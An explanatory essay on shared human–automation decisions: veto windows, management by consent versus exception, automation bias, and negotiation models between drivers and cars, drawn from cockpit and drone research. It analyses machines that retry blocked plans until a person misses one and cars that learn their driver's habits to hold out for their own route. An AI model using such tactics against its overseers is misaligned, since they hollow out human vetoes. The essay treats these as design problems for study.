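# Veto power and management by exception in shared human–automation decisions

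## What a veto is and how management by exception works

People share decisions with automated systems in cockpits, control rooms, missile batteries and public offices, and lately with AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer. In many of these arrangements, the machine does most of the work and a person keeps some power to stop it. A *veto* is the power to block a proposed or pending action in a way the other party cannot reverse. In *management by exception*, a system acts by itself unless a person objects, so the person's role in the decision is often just a veto with a time limit. Both ideas are older than computers, and engineers have given them several names.

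Suppose an automated system manages traffic in a stretch of airspace. It predicts that a storm will close an airliner's route and plans to send the aircraft around to the north. A human controller sits at the screen.

In one version, the plan appears with a button marked "approve", and the airliner keeps to its old route until the controller presses it. This is *management by consent*, in which the system proposes an action but does not carry it out until a person approves. In another version, the plan appears with a 30-second countdown. If the controller presses "reject", the plan is cancelled. Otherwise, the system sends the new route when the countdown ends. This is management by exception, and the 30 seconds are the *veto window*, the time between the announcement of an action and the last moment anyone can stop it.

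The system could also send the new route at once and tell the controller afterwards. It is then too late for a veto, but the controller can still order the airliner back. This is an *override*, which means cancelling, reversing or replacing an action or output that already stands or is under way. Unlike a veto, an override comes after the airliner has turned and burned fuel, and other aircraft may have moved to make room for it. Some actions, such as firing a missile, may be impossible to reverse.

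### The ten-level scale

Engineers usually place such arrangements on a scale of *levels of automation*, which ranks systems by how much they decide and do without a person. The scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on steering underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. In plain words it runs as follows:

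1. The person does the whole job without help from the computer.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a short list.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer recommends one option and carries it out once the person agrees.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to forbid the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
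8. The computer acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program settles whether the person hears of it.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The three versions of the rerouting sit at levels 5, 6 and 7.

The scale measures little besides authority. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, points out that it describes the relationship between person and machine but not the machine's task, so a level 6 system could be choosing a flight path or a target. A system can also operate at several levels at once. Inagaki explains this using later work by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A computer might gather and filter all the data by itself but wait for approval before acting. The person then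 approves a plan based on information that the same computer selected.

Miller calls the two middle arrangements "approval" and "override" authority. Approval authority is management by consent. Override authority lets the subordinate proceed, perhaps after an agreed delay, until the supervisor steps in. This second term covers two powers that differ in practice, a veto during the delay and an override after it.

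### What silence means at levels 5 and 6

At both level 5 and level 6, the computer picks one action, carries it out if the controller answers "yes", and does not if the controller answers "no". The levels differ only when the controller does not answer. The computer then does nothing at level 5, but at level 6 it carries out the action once the time for a veto runs out.

The controller may fail to answer because he agrees and sees no need to press anything, is dealing with another aircraft, is still thinking, or has left the room, or because the message never reached his screen. In all these cases, silence has the effect of a refusal at level 5, at least for the time being, and of consent at level 6. The controller also needs a reason to go ahead at level 5, whereas at level 6 he needs a reason to stop and has to find it before the window closes.

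A system that gives people a deadline is not necessarily at level 6. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision with a spoken instruction such as "climb". Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, but they may disregard the instruction if they are certain it is wrong. Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4 because it has no mechanical means of flying the manoeuvre. The aircraft therefore does not start the manoeuvre by itself when the 5 seconds run out.

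Suppose, for illustration, that the rerouting system produces 1,000 plans, 50 of them bad, and that the controller reviews 90 per cent of the good and bad plans alike in time and judges all of those correctly. Under management by consent, 855 of the 950 good plans go ahead, 95 stall, and no bad plan gets through. Under management by exception, all 950 good plans go ahead, but so do 5 bad ones. Exception is therefore better if a bad rerouting does less than 19 times the harm of a stalled good one. This threshold does not depend on how many plans the controller reviews in time, because reviewing more of them reduces both losses in the same proportion. If *b* is the share of plans that are bad and *m* is the share that the controller misses, the good plans stalled under consent make up *m*(1 − *b*) of the total and the bad plans let through under exception make up *mb*, so the break-even ratio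 is (1 − *b*)/*b*.

This explains why management by exception appeals to designers of busy systems whose plans are mostly good and whose mistakes do little harm, and why it alarms people who think about weapons. An attack on the wrong people may well do more than 19 times the harm of a delayed one. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted the scale to attacks in five levels. At the third level, the program selects a target and a human must approve the attack. At the fourth, the human has a limited time to veto it.

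The sum is generous because it assumes that the controller correctly judges every plan he reviews and that the plans he misses are no more likely to be bad than the rest. But the bad plans may well arrive in the same busy minutes when he has no time to look.

### From the factory office to the control room

Management by exception began as advice for managers of people. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), trace the general idea back to engineers such as Henry Towne, who wrote in 1886. Its best-known statement comes from Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". In *Shop Management* (1911, first published in 1903), Taylor describes a manager who is overwhelmed by paperwork because he believes that every letter and report should carry his initials or stamp. He is practising something close to management by consent, and his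 approval has become the firm's bottleneck.

Taylor's "exception principle" reverses the arrangement. The manager receives only condensed reports that compare results with past averages or standards. An assistant first reviews these reports and marks the exceptions, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then understand the state of the business in a few minutes and spend the rest of his day on broader policy and on studying the character of his chief subordinates.

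Advice of this kind spread during the twentieth century to quality control, staff morale and financial ratios. In the mid-1970s, Dekker and Woods write, it entered research on *supervisory control*, the study of people who oversee automated equipment instead of working the process by hand. The principle seemed to fit naturally, with automated subsystems replacing the workers and a computer replacing the assistant who sifted the reports. In 1988 Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation, still wrote in Taylor's spirit that managers should be left alone as long as things go to plan, without the clutter of messages about normal conditions.

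Taylor's manager read about results that had already come in and could take a day to think about them, whereas the supervisor of an automated aircraft or steel mill has to decide whether to veto an action while the process is still running. Theories of supervisory control therefore treat the decision to intervene as a trade-off between gathering more evidence and acting in time.

The other change is in what the supervisor looks for. Dekker and Woods distinguish an *anomaly*, a departure from normal in the process itself, from an *exception*, a judgement that those handling the process are not coping with it or soon will not be. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, and they become an exception if their crews are failing to resolve the conflict. Taylor's assistant could in principle notice that a foreman was not coping. A computer more commonly raises a flag when a measured value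 crosses a preset threshold, which detects anomalies but may miss a failure to cope.

Dekker and Woods summarise a 1976 report on newly automated steel-making at Hoogovens in the Netherlands. According to the report, supervisors could see little of what the automatic process was doing. They frequently let faults grow because they did not know whether the controls were already correcting them, or whether stepping in would interfere with the correction. Dekker and Woods later found a similar hesitation among air traffic controllers.

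### Why the person may not object

A veto is useful only if its holder can recognise a bad plan. Two well-documented human weaknesses, which work in different ways, make that harder.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. It can affect people who are alert and watching the screen. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, cites an experiment by Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. The computer's recommendations required the operators' approval, and the operators' accuracy fell significantly when the recommendations were wrong.

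The experiment concerned approval, so it counts against the idea that management by consent solves the problem. Someone who approves a bad plan because they trust the machine lets it through, just as someone who stays silent does. ICRAC also rejects time-limited vetoes over weapons, arguing that a short window would reinforce the bias and leave no room for doubt. This is an inference rather than a finding of the experiment, but it is reasonable because looking for contrary evidence takes time.

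The other weakness is that people who only monitor lose awareness and skill, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop* problem. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). It is mainly about process plants, where operators watch automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argues from earlier findings, rather than a new experiment, that automation can enlarge the human problems it was meant to remove.

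Operators lose their skill first. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with few actions and no overshoot, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would lack that skill.

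Operators also need to know the current state of the process, and this need bears most directly on veto windows. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge argues that someone who must act sooner can act only on minimal information. In the rerouting example, the controller has 30 seconds. That may be ample for a controller who has been following the traffic closely, but one who looks up from other work has time to read the plan and press a button and hardly enough to judge whether the plan is good.

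Telling operators to pay attention is not enough either. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep effective watch on a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators write a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. The National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, described the resulting jobs in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) as giving operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

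Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer's decisions as they happen when the computer was installed because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see on what basis a person can reject them. This objection is strongest where the computer applies exact rules at high speed, and weaker where the person knows something the computer does not, for instance that the airfield to the north has just closed. A veto is useful mainly when the person has such knowledge.

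She does offer partial remedies. Operators can take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Computers can make decisions by methods and at a pace that an operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) later examined intermediate levels of the ten-level scale as another way to keep operators involved. All of these take time or money, and some give up part of the efficiency for which the firm bought the automation.

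### Four choices in the design of any veto

The ten-level scale runs together several decisions that a designer can make separately.

On the scale, the person supervises and the computer obeys, but the definition of a veto allows either to hold it. Miller describes his own levels in terms of a "supervisor" and a "subordinate" without specifying which is the machine, and software can also refuse a human command. Deciding who holds the veto raises the question of *final authority*, the right to settle a disagreement between person and machine. Inagaki notes that proponents of human-centred automation reserve this authority for the human, and he doubts that qualitative argument alone can show whether that is always right.

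The choice between levels 5 and 6 determines whether the human's silence blocks an action or approves it. That choice should depend on whether a wrong action or a missed one would do more harm, and the answer can differ between two actions of the same system. For example, a system might safely treat an air traffic controller's silence as approval for a small change of speed, but not for a descent through another aircraft's altitude.

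**How long the window is.** The holder has to notice the announcement, understand the plan, form a judgement and press the button before the window closes. Miller warns that a supervisor may not be able to intervene in time, and that a late intervention may destabilise the system. A longer window also gives the storm more time to move, so a plan that was good when the countdown began may be out of date when it ends.

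Level 6 specifies what happens if the controller stays silent, but not whether the system can retry an action he has blocked. Suppose he rejects the northern route and the system proposes the same plan a minute later, with a fresh countdown. He has to object every time, and a single lapse lets the plan through. If he catches each attempt with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that he blocks all of ten attempts is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If the system can keep retrying until he misses an attempt, he can only delay the plan, not veto it. But if retries are banned and he pressed "reject" by mistake, the airliner stays on course for the storm.

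## Why a veto is made final, and what happens when person and machine negotiate instead

A designer could guard against a mistaken rejection by letting the system set aside the controller's objection after a second look. But this would also weaken the controller's power to protect the airliner from a bad plan.

### Three roles in a shared decision

The ten-level scale covers little of how a plan is made. In 2007, Bruni and colleagues introduced the Human–Automation Collaboration Taxonomy (HACT), which splits a shared decision into three roles. The *moderator* keeps the process moving, for instance by prompting for the next step or enforcing a time limit. The *generator* analyses the data and builds workable plans. The *decider* chooses one of those plans and holds the veto.

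The taxonomy scores each role from 2, where a person fills it alone, to −2, where a machine does, with 0 where they share it equally. A decider score of 2 means only the person makes the final decision and the machine cannot veto it. The Patriot air-defence system scores (−2, −2, 1). Its software controls the timing and supplies the only plan, which the operator has about 15 seconds to veto. The ten-level scale would put the Patriot at level 6, which describes the veto but not the operator's dependence on the machine for everything before it.

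In HACT, the veto is a separate step between selecting a plan and executing it. Veto power in the taxonomy is "nonnegotiable", meaning that once one side has vetoed a decision, the other cannot supersede it. The process then starts again without a plan. A veto can therefore force inaction but not a particular action. If both sides hold a veto, no plan is executed until they agree.

The developers of HACT tested three versions of a planning tool with 20 US Navy personnel, who had to match Tomahawk missiles on ships and submarines to missions. In all three versions, operators controlled the pace and made the final decision. In the first, they did most of the matching by hand from tables of data. The second added a search algorithm, and operators could choose and rank its criteria and then edit its answer. In the third, the software did most of the planning, and operators could adjust only a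 few criteria.

Performance did not differ significantly between the first two versions (p = 0.119), but it was significantly worse with the third than with the first (p = 0.011) or the second (p = 0.031). Having the final decision did not make up for having little part in making the plan. However, the third version also replaced the tables with a graphical display, which may explain some of the difference.

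### The case for finality

The most basic argument for making a veto final is that an objection is only advice if the other side can reverse it. *Mixed-initiative* robots, which both the human operator and the software can switch between remote control and autonomous driving, show what can happen when neither side has the last word. In the engineering thesis *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, Rothfuß (2022) describes one such system, by Chiou and colleagues, that could switch back and forth continually because nothing settled the conflict. In an earlier system by Owan and colleagues, the software gave up its request or its resistance after a fixed time, so the operator prevailed.

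This argument shows that somebody or something has to end the dispute, but the party that objected first does not have to be the one to do it. A supervisor or a rule that both sides know in advance could settle it.

Speed is another reason to make a veto final. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) argues that under time pressure, a robust plan that is good enough and quickly produced is often preferable to one that takes long to compute, since the longer calculation may rest on wrong assumptions. The same reasoning applies to a long exchange of objections. Speed can also be a reason to give the machine the final say. Rothfuß describes a robot that an operator steers through a brain–computer interface, where the software makes the final choice of direction because the operator's commands may arrive too late. The argument from speed is weak when a decision can wait.

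Finality also makes it clearer who is responsible for the result. Most of the systems Rothfuß reviews use a *leader–follower design*, in which one partner always prevails in a disagreement and the other can only propose. The leader is usually the person, who then clearly remains responsible for what the whole system decides. Such designs are also simpler to build because the software does not need a model of human behaviour.

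But a clear answer about responsibility may still be unfair. An operator with 15 seconds to review a single plan from the machine has final authority, yet he may have no real chance to reach a different decision. To hold him responsible, one would also want to know what he could see and how long he had to think.

Designers also expect people to accept a machine more readily if it does not contradict them, but the evidence is mixed. In experiments that Rothfuß summarises, a robot and a person moved an object together. The robot pushed harder when its force aligned with the person's and eased off when it did not. The pairs performed better, but participants found the robot's role changes hard to follow. A fixed leader avoids that confusion, though a visible rule for changing roles might too.

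### What a final veto costs

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1 per cent are wrong. The person with the veto stops 60 per cent of the wrong actions and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the right ones. That prevents 60 errors and blocks 495 good actions. The veto therefore reduces total harm only if an executed error does more than 8.25 times (495/60) as much harm as a wrongly blocked action.

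In general, let *b* be the share of actions that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong actions that the holder stops, and *r* the share of right actions that the holder blocks. Let *H* be the harm of an executed error and *D* the cost of a wrongly blocked action. The veto is worth having if

*H*/*D* > (1 − *b*)*r* / (*bs*).

A holder who cannot tell right actions from wrong ones blocks both at the same rate, so *r* equals *s* and the threshold in the example rises to 99. When most actions are right, false alarms raise the threshold sharply. If the holder caught every error but also blocked 5 per cent of the good actions, the threshold would be 4.95. If he caught only 60 per cent of the errors but blocked just 1 per cent of the good actions, it would be 1.65.

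This inequality shows when a block is better than no block, but not whether the block should be final. Suppose an independent reviewer checks the blocked actions and releases 70 per cent of the good ones and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the bad ones. The review restores about 347 good actions and lets 6 bad ones through. A final block is then better only if letting a bad action through does more than about 58 times as much harm as blocking a good one. If the ratio is between 8.25 and 58, the system should have an objector whose decisions are open to review.

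The calculation assumes that the review takes no effort, that there is time for it, and that the reviewer can tell the two kinds of block apart. If the overruled party does the reviewing and keeps its original plan every time, all 60 errors return.

A veto must also leave the situation tolerable. If the airliner is flying towards a storm, stopping a bad detour does not make it safe. Let *N* be the harm of doing nothing when the proposed action is wrong. Each stopped error prevents only *H* − *N* of harm, so *H* − *N* has to replace *H* in the inequality. If doing nothing is as harmful as the error, even a perfect judge gains nothing from a veto and would need the power to choose another route.

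The overruled party's information is also lost. Rothfuß gives the example of a highly automated car that receives data from other vehicles about traffic further ahead. If the driver has the final say, they can ignore a sound objection based on those data. If the car has the final say, it can ignore a sound objection from a driver who sees the nearby traffic better because something is blocking the car's sensors. Similarly, Cummings notes that planning software can take into account only the quantifiable variables that its designers thought critical. A person may know about a variable the designers left out.

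Some designs recover part of this information while keeping a leader. Della Penna and colleagues, whose work Rothfuß summarises, built an assistance system that made the steering wheel less stiff when a driver had several ways to avoid an obstacle. The change encouraged a faster decision, but the driver could compensate for it and kept full authority. In their experiment, drivers crashed less and responded sooner.

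Another approach is to shift leadership between the person and the machine. A car might choose the manoeuvre while the driver is distracted and return that choice to him when he is attentive again. It would have to do so even if it still had good reason to choose a different manoeuvre, so one side's information goes unused at any given moment.

### Bargaining with equal authority

Rothfuß proposes that neither partner should lead. In his *emancipated* designs, person and machine have equal authority and keep making offers until both have offered the same option. Here, a machine "prefers" an option if its program gives it a higher score.

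If the partners had the same goal, reasoned equally well and could instantly share everything they knew, they would agree. But in traffic there is far too much to share. Rothfuß proposes that bargaining can combine their information indirectly. A partner with strong reasons for an option holds out for it longer, and the other can respond to this without being told the reasons.

Negotiation only makes sense under certain conditions. Rothfuß assumes that the partners are about equally good at making the decision. There must be few enough options for a person to keep in mind, and he suggests about four. The partners cannot withdraw an offer, and they must be under some pressure to agree.

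The assumption of equal skill does not hold in many cases. According to Cummings, automation is generally better at well-practised tasks with reliable sensors and little uncertainty, and cars with radar can brake much more effectively than people can. Human judgement matters more as uncertainty grows. When one partner is clearly the better judge, equal authority lets the other delay a good decision.

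### How the negotiation model works

Rothfuß builds two mathematical models of such bargaining. The first comes from negotiation theory, which engineers originally developed for programs that bargain with one another. Each side scores every option between 0 and 1, for instance by a weighted sum of the time and fuel it saves. Neither side sees the other's scores. Each also has a *target utility*, the lowest score it is currently willing to settle for, and this target falls as the deadline approaches:

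target at time *t* = (score of the best option) × (1 − (*t*/*T*)^(1/*ε*)).

Here *T* is the deadline and *ε* is the *concession rate*. At *ε* = 1 the target falls in a straight line. A negotiator with a higher rate concedes early, while one with a lower rate holds out until near the deadline.

Suppose a car and its driver have 10 seconds to choose one of three routes, and both have a concession rate of 1.

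| Route | Car's score | Driver's score |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| South | 0.2 | 1.0 |

1. The car opens with North and the driver with South.
2. At every moment, each side looks for the option whose score is closest to its target without falling below it. If this is an option it has not yet offered, it offers it.
3. After 3 seconds the driver's target has fallen to 0.7, so he offers Middle. The car's current offer, North, is still worth more to it than Middle, so it declines.
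4. After 4 seconds the car's target has fallen to 0.6. Middle is now acceptable to the car as well, and they have a deal.

Neither side gets its first choice, but both avoid a route they score very low. The driver could have got his first choice, though. If he had kept insisting on South, the car would have offered Middle after 4 seconds and South after 8.

This weakness results from guaranteeing an agreement. Rothfuß proves that the person and machine always agree before the deadline if they never make later offers at the same instant. A designer can secure the agreement by giving even the machine's least preferred option a score above zero. The machine will then have offered every option before time runs out, including whichever one the person is holding out for. Rothfuß acknowledges that a person could take advantage of this and that the person has the higher authority if the two do not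 otherwise agree.

The full model therefore lets the machine learn how its partner bargains. It starts with a list of possible concession rates and scoring weights, all equally probable. After each offer, it rules out the combinations that would not have produced that offer. It also learns from silence, because a more yielding partner would already have conceded.

The machine then predicts how the bargaining would end if it conceded at different rates. It multiplies the score of each predicted outcome by *β* raised to the power of the time needed to reach it, where *β* is a number up to 1 that the designer sets. In the example, suppose the car has learned the driver's habits and can either settle for Middle after 3 seconds or hold out for 9, when the driver's target reaches 0.1 and he offers North. If *β* is 0.95 per second, Middle is worth 0.6 × 0.95³, or about 0.51, and North is worth 0.95⁹,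 or about 0.63, so the car should hold out. If *β* is 0.8, the values are about 0.31 and 0.13, so it should settle. Rothfuß suggests changing the rate between rounds of bargaining, because a rapidly changing machine would be hard to predict for a partner who is also adapting.

Such a machine may win because it bargains well, even if its route is worse. In buyer–seller trials by Vahidov and colleagues, which Rothfuß cites, software strategies outperformed the human negotiators. The designer also sets the scores, so a manufacturer that exaggerated the value of the routes the car ranks highest would make the car less likely to concede without giving it better information.

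### How the war of attrition works

The second model adapts a game that the biologist John Maynard Smith proposed in 1974 to describe contests between animals. Each side tries to outlast the other, and waiting costs both of them. In Rothfuß's version, the cost *c*(*t*) is the same for both and rises with time. It can rise slowly at first and then steeply, which creates a soft deadline.

With two options, each side has a stake *δ*, the difference in value between its preferred option and the other one. Each side knows its own stake but has only a probability distribution for its partner's. If neither has given in yet, a side that waits a moment longer adds to its loss from delay but gains *δ* if the partner gives in during that moment. It should keep waiting while the chance that the partner gives in during that moment, multiplied by *δ*, is greater than the added loss, and give in when the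 two are equal.

Rothfuß derives from this the time *τ* at which a side should give in:

*c*(*τ*) = ∫₀^*δ* *x* · *f*(*x*)/(1 − *F*(*x*)) d*x*.

Here *f* is the probability density of the partner's stake, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that this stake is no larger than *x*. The fraction measures how likely the partner's stake is to lie close to *x*, given that it is at least *x*.

In an invented example, suppose the fraction is *x*/3 and the cost rises by one point per second. The integral is then *δ*³/9. A driver with a stake of 2 points gives in after about 0.9 seconds, whereas a car with a stake of 3 would have waited for 3 seconds. The car wins because its stake is larger, although neither side has told the other its stake. In this model, anyone who pretends to have a larger stake has to bear the cost of waiting.

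When there are more than two options, the game runs in stages, and each stage ends when one side gives in and offers a new option. Four options allow at most three stages. The side that gave in has learned that its partner's stake was larger than its own, so it revises its estimate and works out a new time to give in. The winner keeps to its earlier plan.

Rothfuß proves that these strategies form an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, given what it has learned from the other's moves. The proof assumes that both sides treat each stage as if it were the last. He considers this realistic because people rarely think many moves ahead, but a partner who looked further ahead might do better.

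The war of attrition does not guarantee an agreement by any fixed time, and Rothfuß considers it unsuitable for highly time-sensitive situations. A machine built on it may persist without giving in. He writes that a fixed deadline favors the machine in this model and the person in the negotiation model. The two have equal authority only while they can still reach an agreement. After that, a rule has to settle the matter, which gives the final say to whichever side the rule favors.

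### Trials with people

Rothfuß first examined whether the two models describe how people make concessions. He had planned to pair participants with each other, but pandemic restrictions in 2020 prevented this, so each participant ran a program alone and negotiated with software. Each round offered four options, worth between 1 and 7 points to the participant and different, hidden amounts to the software. The two sides had 12 seconds to agree. Participants could not take back a choice, and they scored nothing without an agreement.

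In some rounds the software made no concessions, so that participants would not assume it had to. Rothfuß concludes that both models are suitable for describing human concessions. The task favours this result because it imposes a deadline and forbids withdrawals, as the negotiation model does. People might bargain differently if they could change their minds.

Rothfuß then tested working designs in two simulated settings. In the first, participants operated a search-and-rescue robot that could run under remote control or drive itself. The simulated site included six areas where operator and software conflicted over control. He compared Chiou's switching system, which was prone to continual switching, with a version that added negotiation. He used objective performance measures and the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels.

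In the second experiment, participants guided a highly automated car through a grid of streets in a driving simulator. The experiment compared four designs: two with a fixed leader, either the human or the machine, and two based on the negotiation model and the war of attrition. The objective measure was additional travel time, and participants also rated the designs in questionnaires.

Rothfuß reports that the new designs performed significantly better overall than the existing approaches and that participants preferred them. This counts against the view that people will accept a machine only if they can always overrule it. It also suggests that the information lost under a fixed leader is worth recovering, at least when a wrong choice means a longer drive.

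Bargaining may take too long when a choice could cause a collision. Rothfuß chose the 12 seconds in his first study by allowing about 3 seconds, a typical reaction time in driving, for each of the four options. At that rate, a pilot who should respond to a collision warning within 5 seconds has time to consider one option, perhaps two. People can sometimes settle such conflicts faster through touch. In an earlier experiment by Rothfuß and colleagues, two people with linked steering wheels had to swerve around obstacles, and they generally resolved their disagreements. But both partners were human, and the result may not hold when one is a machine.

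Simulator experiments also cannot establish who would be liable for an accident. Rothfuß leaves liability outside the scope of his thesis, and his designs make it harder to assign. Suppose the car keeps proposing its route until the driver accepts it, and then crashes. The driver agreed to the route, but the manufacturer chose the scores that made the car persist. With a human leader, the driver could at least have insisted on his own choice.

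Rothfuß also keeps one power out of the bargaining altogether. In all his designs the person can still switch the machine off.

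## Consent and exception compared among airline pilots and drone operators

Designers who give a person the final say still have to choose whether the automation waits for that person's approval (management by consent) or acts unless the person objects (management by exception). Researchers have studied this choice mainly with airline pilots, who work with automation every day, and with people supervising simulated drones.

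### What airline pilots want

In the late 1990s, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as their reason.

However, their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical.

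Some of this shift fits the rerouting calculation, which favours management by exception when mistakes do little harm. Time pressure can also favour exception, because a good action that waits for approval does more harm when there is little time to recover. High workload is harder to defend as a reason, because the break-even point in the calculation does not depend on how many proposals a person reviews. The respondents may have been thinking of the button presses that exception saves the pilot.

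In the same survey, 78.2 per cent of the pilots said that automation had surprised them. Many also said that it was too easy to override, too difficult to override, or both. The two complaints are compatible, because a pilot might disconnect an autopilot with an accidental push and still need many keystrokes to correct a stored route.

Pilots seem to have trouble replacing an automated proposal more often than refusing one. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites a study of pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. More than 75 per cent of the problems they reported with overriding the automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. A pilot can refuse a proposal just by saying no, but replacing it requires working out an alternative and entering it in a form the computer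 accepts, often during a busy descent.

### Why pilots approve what they should refuse

Consent gives pilots control only if they notice when a proposal is bad. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots do, by having 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents in a simulator. The pilots also had to respond to clearances, which are air traffic control instructions permitting a change of route, speed or altitude. Each descent contained a different conflict between what the pilot should have wanted and what the automation was about to do.

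An earlier paper by Olson and Sarter (1999), *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, sorts such conflicts into two groups. In a *goal conflict*, the clearance itself is either inappropriate, because it clashes with a regulation or another constraint on the flight, or impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an *implementation conflict*, the clearance may be sensible, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an undesirable way.

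The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to refuse the proposed action or intervene. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

Olson's review gives an example of automation doing more than expected. When air traffic control moves an arriving aircraft to a different runway, the pilot enters the new runway into the flight management computer, which stores the route and works out how to fly it. On some aircraft, the computer then deletes all the altitude restrictions the pilot has entered for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions obsolete. But if the new runway runs parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet the old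 restrictions. A pilot who does not notice the deletion will fly through an altitude limit despite having entered the new runway correctly.

The pilot in this example knowingly agreed to a change of runway but not to the loss of the altitude restrictions. A pilot who consents to an instruction therefore does not necessarily consent to everything the computer will do to carry it out. If the display shows only the instruction, even a careful pilot may approve a change they did not intend.

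Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. According to Olson's review, pilots of highly automated aircraft have largely stopped scanning all their instruments and instead check particular ones to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect. These checks can reveal that an expected action has not happened, but they are much less likely to reveal an extra action, since the pilot has no reason to look where it appears on the display.

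In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The flight management computer can also show only a small part of its data at a time, so pilots have to realise they need a piece of information and remember where to find it.

Pilots may miss more errors in clearances when they do not have to type them in. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that automatically loaded digital clearances from air traffic control into the aircraft's computers. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some looked for a fault in the autopilot. Typing in the altitude by hand would have given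 them a reason to compare it with their current altitude.

In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to poor detection. Automation bias cannot explain the effect of low trust. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation had paid less attention to how it worked and were therefore worse at predicting it. If so, telling pilots to be more suspicious would not help them much.

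Sometimes an automated proposal is too complicated to check. Olson's review mentions a study of a flight-planning aid that did not account for where hazardous weather was heading. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions. They could have refused, but to see the risk they would have had to redo much of the aid's calculation with the weather's movement included.

### Does consent catch more errors than exception?

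The 2001 experiment tested only consent, so it does not show that the pilots would have done better under exception.

The earlier rerouting calculation assumed that the controller correctly judges every plan he reviews, which is too optimistic for these pilots. Suppose a pilot receives 100 bad proposals and reviews 90 in time. If the pilot recognises nine in ten of those as bad, 9 bad proposals go ahead under consent. Under exception, 19 do, because the 10 unreviewed proposals also go ahead. If the pilot recognises only half, the figures are 45 and 55. Consent stops the same 10 extra proposals in both cases, but this reduces failures by more than half when the pilot recognises nine in ten and by less than a fifth when the pilot recognises half.

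The pilots' preference for consent is reasonable, but better displays may prevent more errors than switching from management by exception to management by consent. In the example, raising the poor judge's detection rate from 50 to 70 per cent would stop 18 more bad proposals under either arrangement.

The sum also assumes that pilots check proposals equally carefully under consent and exception, which may not be true. Under consent, a queue of proposals gives a busy pilot a reason to approve some without reading them. Under exception, the pilot can ignore routine proposals and spend the time on any that look suspicious at a glance. Only direct comparisons can show how much these habits matter, and most such comparisons come from research on drones.

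### Drone operators under both arrangements

Armed forces want one operator to supervise several drones at once, where a single large drone used to need several operators. Under management by consent, each drone may have to wait for an answer while the operator is busy with another. Management by exception removes many of these waits, which makes it attractive to military planners.

Two experiments by Ruff and colleagues nevertheless favoured consent. Reynolds (2009) summarises both in a master's thesis, *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*. In the first, which Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published in 2002, operators supervised multiple simulated air vehicles with the help of a decision aid. Consent led to a more efficient mission than exception, and to higher *situation awareness*, an operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In the second,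 from 2004, exception produced a higher workload and poorer performance than consent.

The higher workload is surprising, since management by exception is supposed to save work. Perhaps operators who did not trust the aid still tried to check every proposal, but had to do so before a countdown ended. Under management by consent, they could leave a proposal until they were ready for it.

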